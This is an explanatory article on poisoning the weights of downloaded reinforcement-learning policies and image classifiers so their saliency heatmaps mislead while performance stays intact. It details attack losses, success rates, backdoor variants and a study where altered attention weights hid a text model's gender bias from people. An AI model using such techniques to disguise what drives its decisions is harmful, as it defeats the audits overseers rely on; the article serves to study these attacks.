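# Model poisoning of downloaded deep reinforcement learning policies to corrupt their explanations

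## Background: downloaded policies, saliency maps and poisoning

A deep reinforcement learning policy is a neural network that has learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation to bring the most reward. Training one can take more computing power than a person or organisation has, so people often download a trained policy from a model hub, a public website where anyone may upload models. Model poisoning is tampering with such a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. One form leaves the policy's performance almost unchanged but corrupts its explanations, the heatmaps people use to see which parts of the input led to an action.

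*Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (Huai, Sun et al., 2020) describes this attack for agents that play Atari games. Suppose an attacker retrains a policy for Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and someone then downloads it. The downloader lets it play a few games and finds that it scores as well as advertised. To see whether the policy relies on the ball and the paddle, the downloader then makes saliency maps, heatmaps that score each pixel by its importance to a decision. The retrained policy plays about as well as the original, but its maps highlight pixels other than those that mattered most to the original.

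The attacker has to preserve the policy's score because, as Huai and colleagues observe, a downloader would notice a lower score in a few validation games and reject the policy at once. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that people who evaluate a pretrained model look mainly at its performance in their own environment and rarely at how its network is built.

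Saliency maps are worth checking because a high score can come from a bad strategy. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained agents on game screens with "hint pixels", dots at the top of each frame that encoded the move a strong expert agent would make. Control agents saw random dots in the same place. All the agents reached average scores at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. They could with saliency maps, which highlighted the dots for the hint-reading agents. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout. After watching the plain videos, 48 per cent judged the hint-reading agent more robust, but only 26 per cent did after seeing the same videos with maps. The survey was small, but it suggests that maps help people recognise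 bad strategies, and a downloader loses that help when the maps are false.

### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives a state, which describes the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the state is a stack of the last four screens, each converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. The actions are the legal joystick and button moves, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The reward is the change in the game score, reduced to +1, 0 or −1 during training so that the same settings would suit every game.

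A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Huai and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a point scored 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point scored now.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced, reaches a policy by way of prediction. It takes in the state and puts out one Q-value per action: the return that the network predicts if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Nobody can tell the network the correct Q-values in advance, so training exploits a consistency between neighbouring steps that goes by the name of the Bellman equation. The value of an action now should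 equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The Bellman error is the squared gap between the two sides, and training minimises its average:

J(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

The present state and action are s and a, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. E is an average over steps of play that the agent has stored, sampled at random during training. The network's weights are θ, and θ⁻ are the weights of a target network, an older copy that stays fixed for a while. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) notes that freezing this copy makes learning much more stable.

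For example, suppose the network gives "move left" a Q-value of 5.0. The agent moves left, knocks out a brick for a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose best Q-value is 6.0 according to the target network. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 6.0 = 6.94, the gap is 1.94, and the Bellman error is about 3.76. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the older, tabular form of Q-learning, in which the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way to the target. With a fraction of 0.1, it rises from 5.0 to 5.194, and the error falls to about 3.05. Training a DQN shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, rather than overwriting a table entry. Because all states and actions share those weights, other Q-values move a little too.

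A softmax policy network instead outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues studied agents of this kind, and their network also outputs an estimate of the return from the current state.

### Four kinds of saliency map

Some policies, such as short sets of rules, are readable by design. For the rest, people use post-hoc methods, as Saulières and others call them, which explain the policy after training without changing it. Huai and colleagues list four that are widely used on game agents. Gradient and Jacobian saliency differentiate the network, so they need its weights. Object and perturbation saliency change the screen and record how the outputs respond, so they work even when the weights are secret.

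*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient saliency for image classifiers. If a classifier's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would measure that pixel's importance. A deep network computes a more complicated function, but a weighted sum approximates it near any particular image, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A small change in the brightness of a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot. Back-propagation computes all these derivatives in a single pass, working layer by layer from the output to the input.

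For a DQN, the score is the Q-value of the chosen action, and Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) write the map as ∂Q(s, a)/∂s in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Huai and colleagues define their map with the same kind of derivative. They describe their method as also using class activation maps (heatmaps built from a network's convolutional layers), but nothing in their formula corresponds to these.

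Jacobian saliency is a similar method that uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of several outputs with respect to every input. Wang and colleagues built a DQN with two internal streams. The value stream estimates how good the current state is, and the advantage stream estimates how much better or worse each action is than that. They took the absolute derivative of each stream with respect to the input frames. On the driving game Enduro, the value map was bright at the score display and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly dark until a car was directly ahead.

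Atrey, Clary and Jensen, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), describe the method more generally, as the Jacobian of the network's output scores with respect to a stack of input images. That description makes it hard to distinguish from gradient saliency. The practical question is which output to differentiate, and the choice can matter. Wang and colleagues found that, after training on the game Seaquest, the gap between the best and second-best Q-values averaged about 0.04, in states worth about 15 on average. A map of a Q-value may therefore show mostly what makes the situation good and very little of why the agent went left instead of right.

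Object saliency measures how the Q-value changes when an object is removed from the screen. Iyer and colleagues locate each object by template matching, which slides a small picture of the object, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, across the screen until it matches. They then paint over the object with the background colour and subtract the new Q-value from the old one. If removing a ghost raises the Q-value from 5.0 to 6.5, the ghost scores −1.5, and the negative score means it is bad for the agent. The method needs two runs of the network per object and a set of template pictures, but no derivatives.

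Perturbation saliency does something similar without knowing what the objects are. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the screen I around one location:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is a blurred copy of the whole screen, M is a spot with values near 1 at the chosen location that fade to 0 around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without deleting it. The importance of the location is half the squared distance between the network's pre-softmax action scores with and without the blur. For a DQN, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, give the equivalent as |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, where s′ is the perturbed state. Greydanus and colleagues moved the spot across an 80-by-80-pixel frame in five-pixel steps, so each map required 256 blurred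 frames.

The main argument for gradient maps is that they are faster to compute than perturbation maps. Xing and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a green object. The gradient maps were quick to make but noisy, with bright spots on irrelevant features, while the perturbation maps picked out the agent and its target but took much longer. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the noise arises because changing a screen in the direction of the gradient tends to move it off the data manifold, the small part of the input space where real inputs lie. A bright pixel may therefore reflect a change that could never appear in the game. Someone who downloads a policy has its weights and can use any of the four methods.

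### What an attacker can change, and when

Attackers can make a policy or its explanations go wrong in several ways, which differ in what the attacker changes and when. The literature sometimes uses the names of these attacks interchangeably.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | The observations that reach the policy | While the finished policy is running |
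| Data poisoning | The data or rewards from which the policy learns | Before or during training |
| Backdoor | The policy, by way of its data or its parameters, and later an input that carries the trigger | Before use, and again during use |
| Model poisoning aimed at explanations | The parameters alone | After the original training, before the download |

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe such attacks by what changes and what stays the same. In the standard attack through altered inputs, a small disturbance turns an input x into x′, which barely changes the model's output but drastically changes the explanation. Huai and colleagues built a version for game agents, separate from their model poisoning attack, that changes the action too. They computed one fixed patch of noise and added it to a corner of the screen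 at the tenth of time steps where the Q-values of the different actions varied least, since a wrong move does little harm there. In their Pong example, the agent went up when it should have gone down, and the Jacobian map failed to mark the corner that had caused the error. This attack requires access to the agent's input during play, which model poisoning does not.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as control over part of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. A reinforcement learning agent largely generates its own data by acting, so the reward is an obvious thing for an attacker to falsify. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, treats reward poisoning as a separate threat and lists policy collapse among its effects. Both attacks require a way to interfere with the training process.

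A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in the observation or, in two-player games, a particular sequence of moves by the opponent, as *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) recounts. Backdoors can also target explanations, and Baniecki and Biecek distinguish three versions. The trigger may change only the heatmap, change the model's output and shift the heatmap to a harmless area as a red herring, or change the output while leaving the heatmap as it was, which they call full disguise.

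"Backdoor" describes what a model does, while "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" describe how someone tampered with it, so the categories overlap. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by editing the weights of a trained policy, as Vyas and colleagues do.

Model poisoning aimed at explanations needs no trigger, so the heatmaps are wrong in ordinary play from the first frame. Baniecki and Biecek call it model manipulation. In their notation, the attacker replaces a model f with f′ such that f′(x) ≈ f(x) on every input x in the data, while the explanations differ on all of them. Huai and colleagues' version, MPDRLI, retrains a finished DQN on the usual Bellman error plus a penalty on the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest. The same kind of retraining can also help the user. Xing and colleagues trained new policies to imitate old ones while suppressing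 the gradient at pixels that perturbation maps had marked as unimportant, and obtained cleaner gradient maps and good task performance.

Sources differ on whether to classify this attack as a training-time or post-training attack. Huai and colleagues introduce it as an attack on "the training stage", in contrast to altered inputs at the testing stage. Yet in their threat model, the attacker cannot see the original training data or take part in the original training. The attacker has only the finished network and collects fresh data by letting it play. Their label follows a common convention; NIST likewise counts control of a model's parameters among training-time attacks. Vyas and colleagues call tampering with a finished policy a post-training attack. Their term fits downloaded policies better because it makes clear how little access the attacker needs. Anyone who can download a policy,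 retrain it and upload the result under a plausible name could try the attack.

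## The 2019 experiment: image classifiers retrained to give misleading heatmaps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, tried this attack on image classifiers before anyone tried it on game agents. They downloaded trained networks from torchvision, a public library of vision models, and retrained them to produce misleading heatmaps while classifying photographs almost as accurately as before. One of their pictures shows a circus elephant pulling a fire truck. The network classified it as "Indian elephant" before and after retraining, but one form of retraining moved the heatmap's highlight to a different object, and another moved it to the frame of the picture.

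Heo and colleagues had in mind a dishonest developer rather than a stranger who uploads a tampered model. A developer whose crime-prediction model relies on race could retrain it so that an auditor's heatmaps no longer show this. A company could do the same to escape liability after its self-driving car crashed. Someone who planned to upload the model to a hub could retrain it in the same way.

### A loss with a penalty on the heatmap

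The attacker starts from the finished network and keeps training it, with a loss that has two terms:

L(w) = L_C(w) + λ L_F(w)

w stands for the network's weights. L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which rises when the network mislabels its training images, which are photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. L_F is a penalty that rises the further the heatmap is from what the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The heatmap is computed from the network's weights, so the attacker can differentiate the penalty with respect to them and reduce it by ordinary training.

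Heo and colleagues attacked two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM combines the activity of a late network layer with gradients to produce a coarse map. LRP passes a class's score back through the network layer by layer and gives each pixel a positive or negative relevance. Attacking the pixel-level LRP map directly did not work well, so they attacked the LRP map at the last convolutional layer and found that the pixel-level map changed with it.

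They tried four penalties. Three are "passive": they make the map uninformative. The location penalty pulls the map towards a fixed mask m, and for one image it is

L_F = (1/d) Σⱼ (hⱼ − mⱼ)²

where hⱼ is the heat at position j and d is the number of positions. The mask is 1 in a frame along the edges, one seventh of the image wide on each side, and 0 inside it. Suppose the map is a 7-by-7 grid with the value 1 on four central cells that cover a dog and 0 elsewhere. It differs from the mask by 1 on those four cells and on the 24 cells of the frame, so the penalty is 28/49, or about 0.57. If retraining raises the frame to 0.9 and leaves 0.1 everywhere else, every cell is off by 0.1 and the penalty drops to 0.01.

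The top-k penalty applies to any heat that the retrained network's map still puts on the hottest k per cent of pixels in the original network's map. The heat can go anywhere else. The centre-of-mass penalty pushes the average position of the heat away from where it was in the original map.

The remaining penalty is "active", because it makes the map point to a particular wrong object. It swaps the explanations of two classes, c₁ and c₂:

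L_F = ½ (1/d) Σⱼ [(h_c₁,ⱼ(w) − h_c₂,ⱼ(w₀))² + (h_c₂,ⱼ(w) − h_c₁,ⱼ(w₀))²]

Here w₀ is the original weights, and the retrained network's map for c₁ has to match the original network's map for c₂, and vice versa. Heo and colleagues used African elephants and fire trucks as the two classes. They built 1,300 composite images, each a two-by-two block of photographs containing both classes, and varied the positions so that the network could not memorise where each map should go. They trained on 1,100 composites and kept 200 for testing.

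### How often it worked

Heo and colleagues retrained three standard classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, with each penalty and each kind of map, then measured accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, started between 72.4 and 76.1 per cent and fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points. They put the typical loss at about 2 points for top-1 accuracy and about 1 point for top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

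To measure success, they set a threshold for each penalty based on how the maps changed during retraining. The passive figures below are the percentages of 10,000 randomly chosen validation images on which the map passed the threshold. The swap figures come from the 200 composites, with the elephant map listed first and the fire-truck map second.

| Penalty | Map attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
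|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Active swap | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Active swap | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |

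The passive attacks passed the threshold on more than half the images in every case but one. The swap was much less reliable and almost never worked on DenseNet121, even though Heo and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 15 there, compared with 2 for the other networks. They suggest that more complex networks resist the swap better, though three networks are too few to establish a trend. They also suggest that their threshold was strict, since some DenseNet121 maps did look altered.

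In the most successful case, VGG19 with LRP, the swap also lowered accuracy on fire trucks from 94 to 78 per cent, a drop that can't be seen in the overall accuracy. Heo and colleagues regard the accuracies on the two swapped classes as close to the originals given the small test set, and with 50 images per class the difference is only eight photographs. Someone who needed the model to recognise fire trucks might still have noticed the drop.

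An attack on one kind of map sometimes altered other kinds too, but not consistently. Retraining against LRP often altered Grad-CAM as well. With the centre-of-mass penalty, between 50 and 66.8 per cent of Grad-CAM maps passed the threshold, depending on the network. Retraining against Grad-CAM altered LRP less often. When Heo and colleagues used the location penalty on ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps, 97.3 per cent of those maps moved to the frame, but only 0.8 per cent of the LRP maps and none of the plain gradient maps did. On DenseNet121, the same attack moved 92.1 per cent of the gradient maps.

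A map can change a great deal without reaching the frame, so a low figure does not mean that the map stayed correct. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, proposed comparing the old and new maps directly, for instance by rank correlation. Heo and colleagues objected in a reply, which NeurIPS also published, that a correlation could not show whether the map had moved where the attacker wanted. That matters to an attacker with a particular target, but the reviewer's measure is more relevant to a user who has lost the true explanation.

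### Is the new heatmap false?

Retraining may make the network rely on different pixels. If it now uses the frame of the picture, a heatmap that highlights the frame is correct, and the attacker has changed how the network decides without hiding anything. One NeurIPS reviewer applied this to the dishonest developer, suggesting that if the new maps look sensible, the developer might have fixed the bias. Another asked what Heo and colleagues meant by a "wrong" explanation and found their original argument unconvincing either way. This reviewer noted that even a little attention to the relevant parts of the image might be enough for the network to classify it.

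The objection has experimental support. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used a very similar penalty for the opposite purpose, to make a network stop relying on the wrong features. They added small grey squares to the corners of images of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the shade, and scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test. Penalising the gradient at the misleading pixels overcame the problem. Because test accuracy improved, the penalty must have changed more than the heatmap.

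Ross and colleagues also built tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising the gradients at the corner pixels made them switch to the top-row rule, and annotating 50 images, 0.2 per cent of the data, could be enough to cause the switch. In a wide range of settings between these extremes, the network used a mixture of both rules. A network that Heo and colleagues retrained might likewise have partly changed which features it relied on.

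The frame in the location penalty takes up one seventh of the image on each side, which adds up to 24/49 of the area, nearly half. A network could learn something from that much background, so common sense does not settle the question for this penalty.

Heo and colleagues answered with a test that removes pixels in the order in which a heatmap ranks them. If the map is right about what the network relies on, the network's score should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write as

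AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x with its i top-ranked features removed)]

where f is the model's output, x is the input and N is the number of features. One of their examples is a model that adds up four features with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its output is 1.0 when all four are present. Removing them from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the output by 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in total, an average of 0.75. In the reverse order the average is 0.50. A higher AOPC therefore means a better ranking for that model.

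Heo and colleagues applied the test to DenseNet121 before and after they retrained it with the top-k penalty on Grad-CAM. They removed pixels from 10,000 validation images in the old map's order, in the new map's order, and at random. With the old map's order, the scores of the original and retrained networks fell along almost identical curves, so the retrained network still depended on the pixels that the original had used. With the new map's order, both networks' scores fell less than with random removal. Heo and colleagues conclude that the new map is "wrong" in the sense that it picks out pixels that matter less to the network than random ones.

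The comparison between the two networks is the weaker part of this evidence. Edin and colleagues found that AOPC scores depend on the model as well as on the quality of the map. A model with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 scores 0.90 with a perfectly correct ranking, against 0.75 for the model above, only because it relies on fewer features. Near-identical curves therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the two networks reason alike. The comparison within the retrained network, where the old map beats random removal and random removal beats the new map, does not have this problem. The correction Edin and colleagues propose rescales the scores for a given model and input, so it cannot reverse the order of two rankings of the same input.

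The test covers only one network, one penalty and one kind of map. It does not show whether the location, centre-of-mass and active maps were also false, or whether the LRP maps were. Heo and colleagues accept that their effect and the one Ross and colleagues found can both occur, depending on the training objective and the model's capacity.

That concession matters for the example closest to their original worry. Heo and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census-style records and found that its LRP map gave high importance to race and sex. They then used a location penalty to remove that importance from the map, and accuracy stayed at 76.8 per cent. They say the developer has obviously not removed the bias, but their evidence is the pixel-removal result, which came from a different network and a different kind of map. Ross and colleagues also suppressed a model's sensitivity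 to named features, but they did it to make the model stop using them. A more direct check would be to change the race and sex in each record and see whether the predictions change.

There is better evidence of this sort for text. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studied attention weights, the numbers some language models use to weight each word, which people often read as explanations. The researchers trained models to put little attention on a set of forbidden words, but the models still relied on those words. In a study with human participants, the altered weights led people to believe that a model biased against gender minorities did not use gender. An explanation can therefore hide a dependence that remains in the model, though finding out whether a particular retrained network does this requires testing its behaviour.

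NeurIPS accepted the paper with reservations. The decision summary (NeurIPS, 2019) calls the examples "far from being sufficient" and the submission a "teaser" whose claims its authors had yet to prove. It adds that parole and credit decisions do not use image classifiers of this kind.

### Priority

Huai and colleagues presented their attack on game agents eight months later, at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2020. It uses nearly the same top-k penalty as Heo and colleagues' attack. They also mention the location attack, in which an attacker could send the heat to the boundary or a corner of the image whatever the input. Their wording there is close to that of the 2019 paper.

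Huai and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, no existing work studies the vulnerability of interpretation methods to model poisoning. This is incorrect for interpretation methods in general, since Heo and colleagues had already studied it in image classifiers. Huai and colleagues added the application to reinforcement learning, with an attacker who, unlike the one in Heo and colleagues' work, does not have the original training data. They also attacked plain gradient maps directly, whereas Heo and colleagues tested only whether their other attacks carried over to those maps.

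### Later work on unchanged predictions

Researchers have since produced misleading explanations for many other models. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also retrains classifiers, so that their heatmaps highlight the edges of the image. Other recent attacks alter each input instead of the model.

Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, changed the explanations of two ImageNet classifiers with a single alteration to each image, without changing the predicted class. Their attacker sees the model's predictions and explanations but not its weights. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) extends the idea to detectors of fake audio. Small changes to the sound blurred and distorted the LRP maps of both real and fake recordings but left the classifications unchanged, though one detector, SpecTTTra, was more resistant than the rest.

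In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, which cites Heo and colleagues, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attack changed CLIP's output probabilities by at most 0.004. They measured the change in the heatmaps by intersection over union, the area that the old and new highlights share divided by the total area they cover. On ImageNet this was between 0.45 and 0.55, which means that, if the two highlights were the same size, the new one covered 62 to 71 per cent of the old one. On Flickr30k, another set of photographs, it reached 0.87 for one version of CLIP, or about 93 per cent by the same calculation, although Babadi and Karimipour describe the manipulation as consistent across datasets.

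## The 2020 attack on Atari agents: how the retraining works

Huai and colleagues assume an attacker who has a finished policy but none of the games it learned from, whereas Heo and colleagues had the original training photographs. The attacker changes only the network's weights, then poses as an ordinary third-party provider and offers the result for download. Huai and colleagues expect this to happen more often than data poisoning, because professional staff usually guard training databases while a stranger can easily pass as a model provider. They base this on opportunity and cite no cases of either attack, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks occur.

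### What the attacker needs

The attacker replaces the missing training data by running the policy in the game and recording the state, action, reward and next state at each step. Huai and colleagues call the result a substitute dataset. It is easy to collect for Atari because anyone can run the games on a computer. They also mention doctors who use saliency maps to understand recommendations for sepsis patients. An attacker could not easily collect substitute data in that setting, because running the policy would require patients or a good simulator of them.

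The attacker must also choose which explanation method to corrupt, because the retraining loss contains the formula for the saliency map. Huai and colleagues don't list this as an assumption in their threat model, but they refer elsewhere to the "targeted interpretation method". The attacker only has to guess which method the downloader will use, and doesn't need access to the downloader's software or to know which moments of play the downloader will inspect. Gradient saliency is a sensible guess because it is fast and needs only the weights.

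The attack could largely fail if the attacker guesses wrongly which explanation method will be used. Heo and colleagues' top-k penalty against Grad-CAM altered nearly all the Grad-CAM maps, but no more than 3.7 per cent of the gradient maps passed the threshold on any network. Huai and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on game agents. An unsure attacker could add a separate penalty for each likely method, but the network would then have to satisfy more conditions while still playing well.

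### The loss

Huai and colleagues retrain the policy to minimise

L(θ) = J(θ) + λ₃ · 1/(T + 1) · Σₜ Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ(sₜ, aₜ; θ)), with j ranging over Pₜ

J(θ) is the average Bellman error, and minimizing it keeps the Q-values accurate enough for good play. The rest of the loss is a penalty on the saliency map. Iⱼ is the importance of pixel j for the action aₜ that the agent took in state sₜ. For gradient saliency, this is the derivative of that action's Q-value with respect to the pixel. Pₜ is the set of the k highest-ranked pixels in the original network's map for that state and action. The penalty sums the exponentials of these pixels' importance scores, averages the sums over the T + 1 time steps, and multiplies the result by a constant λ₃.

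The published formula lacks the index j inside the exponential, so a literal reading would apply the exponential to the whole map once for each pixel in the set. The accompanying text makes clear that the formula is meant to lower the scores of the pixels that originally had the k highest values.

In the experiments k is 706. Huai and colleagues describe the input as a single frame of 84 by 84 pixels, which has 7,056 pixels, so the penalty applies to the top 10 per cent. (The original DQN took in four frames at once and therefore had 28,224 input values, each with its own derivative.)

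#### Why the set of pixels stays fixed

The attacker computes Pₜ from the original weights and keeps it fixed during retraining. If the attacker instead recomputed the top 10 per cent from the current network after every step, the pixels around the ball in Breakout might be in the set at first but would leave it once their scores dropped. Nothing would then hold those scores down, and they could rise again. A fixed set ensures that retraining continues to target the pixels the attacker wants to hide. It also avoids the need to differentiate membership of a top-k list, which changes in jumps and has no useful derivative.

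Ross and colleagues had used almost the same procedure for an honest purpose: to find models that were accurate for different reasons, so that an expert could choose among them. They trained a classifier, marked the inputs where its gradients were largest, and trained another classifier with a penalty on the gradients at those inputs. They then repeated this, adding to the marked inputs each time. On their tiny colour images, the first two models each used one of the two valid rules. The third had no valid rule left to use, and its accuracy was low.

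MPDRLI's loss does not require the network to keep using the penalised pixels, so the doubt about whether Heo and colleagues' new heatmaps were false also applies to MPDRLI.

#### Why retraining starts from the original weights

Huai and colleagues start from the original weights. The network already plays well, so its Bellman error is low and the attacker avoids most of the work of training a policy. Retraining could still make the policy worse, however.

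Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment that resembles this retraining without the saliency penalty. They trained a version of DQN for part of its normal training time and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy went on learning from the original's games. The copy started with the same policy that generated this data, but its scores still fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

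Ostrovski and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to gaps in the data. The original agent nearly always takes the action it rates highest, so its games contain little evidence about the others. As the copy's weights change, its Q-values for those other actions drift. If one drifts too high, the copy starts to take a bad action, and the error goes uncorrected because the copy never learns from its own games. In a related experiment, they added some of the learner's own play to the training data. Making it 10 to 20 per cent of the data reduced the problem substantially, and making it half removed the problem.

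Huai and colleagues write that the attacker collects the substitute dataset by "iteratively running the targeted model", which could mean the original network or the network as it changes during retraining. An attacker who recorded games from the original network only once and then retrained for a long time could easily end up with a policy that plays badly. Recording new games with the changing network during retraining should prevent this, but it takes more computation.

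The attacker could instead drop the Bellman error and train the new network to copy the original's Q-values for every action, since the attacker has the original network and can query it on any state. Ostrovski and colleagues found that this kind of copying greatly narrowed the gap in scores but closed it only in some games.

#### What λ₃ trades off

If λ₃ is too small, the original pixels stay bright, and if it is too large, the policy plays too badly to pass as the original. Huai and colleagues set it to 1.0 and report no other values. Heo and colleagues needed weights between 0.4 and 6 for their top-k penalty, depending on the network and the kind of map. Ross and colleagues recommend a weight that brings the two parts of the loss to a similar size, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments.

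The value 1.0 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the gradients, which depends on the units of pixel brightness. If a network's Q-value has a derivative of 2 with respect to a pixel when brightness runs from 0 to 1, the same network's derivative is only 2/255, or about 0.008, when brightness runs from 0 to 255. The pixel's contribution to the penalty is 7.39 in the first case and 1.008 in the second. Anyone repeating the attack would need to match the scaling as well as λ₃.

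### The gradient

To lower the loss, the attacker needs the derivative of L with respect to the weights. Write δ for the gap inside the Bellman error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)

The target network's weights θ⁻ stay fixed during the step, so only the last term depends on θ. The derivative is then

∂L/∂θ = −2 E[δ · ∂Q(s, a; θ)/∂θ] + λ₃ · 1/(T + 1) · Σₜ Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ) · ∂Iⱼ/∂θ

The part with δ is the usual DQN update. If the Q-value is below its target, δ is positive, and a step against the gradient raises the Q-value.

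The part with Iⱼ is less familiar, because Iⱼ is itself a derivative:

∂Iⱼ/∂θ = ∂²Q/∂θ∂sⱼ

This mixed second derivative measures how a small change in a weight would alter the Q-value's sensitivity to pixel j. The factor exp(Iⱼ) makes the push strongest at the pixels with the highest scores.

For example, suppose a network has one pixel s and two weights in a row, so that Q = v · w · s, with w = 1 and v = 2. The pixel's importance is ∂Q/∂s = vw = 2, and the penalty is exp(2) = 7.39. The penalty's gradient is the penalty times the mixed derivative, which is v = 2 for the weight w and w = 1 for the weight v, so the gradient is 14.78 for w and 7.39 for v. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 reduces w to 0.852 and v to 1.926, which lowers the pixel's importance to 1.64 and the penalty to 5.16. The Q-value at s = 1 also falls from 2 to 1.64, and if 2 had been correct, minimizing the Bellman error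 would raise it again. A real network has many more pixels and weights, so training may be able to restore the Q-value without restoring the pixel's importance.

Software computes the second derivative. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues first compute the heatmap, which already involves a pass of back-propagation, and treat that calculation as part of the network. They then back-propagate through everything to reach the weights. This takes more time and memory than ordinary training but needs no special technique.

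#### An error in the published gradient

Huai and colleagues print this derivative without the factor −2 in the part with δ. Mnih and colleagues left out the same factor when they introduced DQN, but the omission was harmless there because a reader could treat the formula as the direction in which to move the weights, and the 2 only rescales the step.

The omission matters more once a penalty is added. Suppose again that the Q-value is 5.0 and its target is 6.94, so δ is 1.94. The correct gradient is −3.88 times ∂Q/∂θ, and a step against it raises the Q-value towards 6.94. The printed gradient is +1.94 times ∂Q/∂θ, so a step against it would lower the Q-value and increase the error. A step along the printed gradient would correct the Q-value but make the original pixels more important, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Restoring the minus sign but not the 2 would give a workable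 attack, equivalent to doubling λ₃.

The printed formula also has smaller errors, such as using the best action in the current state instead of the next state. These are probably typesetting errors, since programs usually differentiate a loss automatically rather than use a gradient derived by hand. Cai released an implementation of the attack in the public code repository *MPDRLI*. For anyone writing their own, the loss is a better starting point than the printed gradient.

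### Negative gradients

The exponential creates a more serious problem, which correcting the misprints would not fix. Gradients can be negative. Brightening a pixel slightly raises the Q-value if the gradient there is 2 and lowers it at the same rate if the gradient is −2, so the Q-value is equally sensitive to the pixel in both cases. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) therefore measures an input's importance by the magnitude of its gradient and highlights the inputs where that magnitude is large.

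The exponential treats positive and negative values very differently. The table compares it with the absolute value, which Heo and colleagues used in their top-k penalty, and with the square, which Ross and colleagues used.

| Gradient at the pixel | Exponential | Absolute value | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 2 | 4 |

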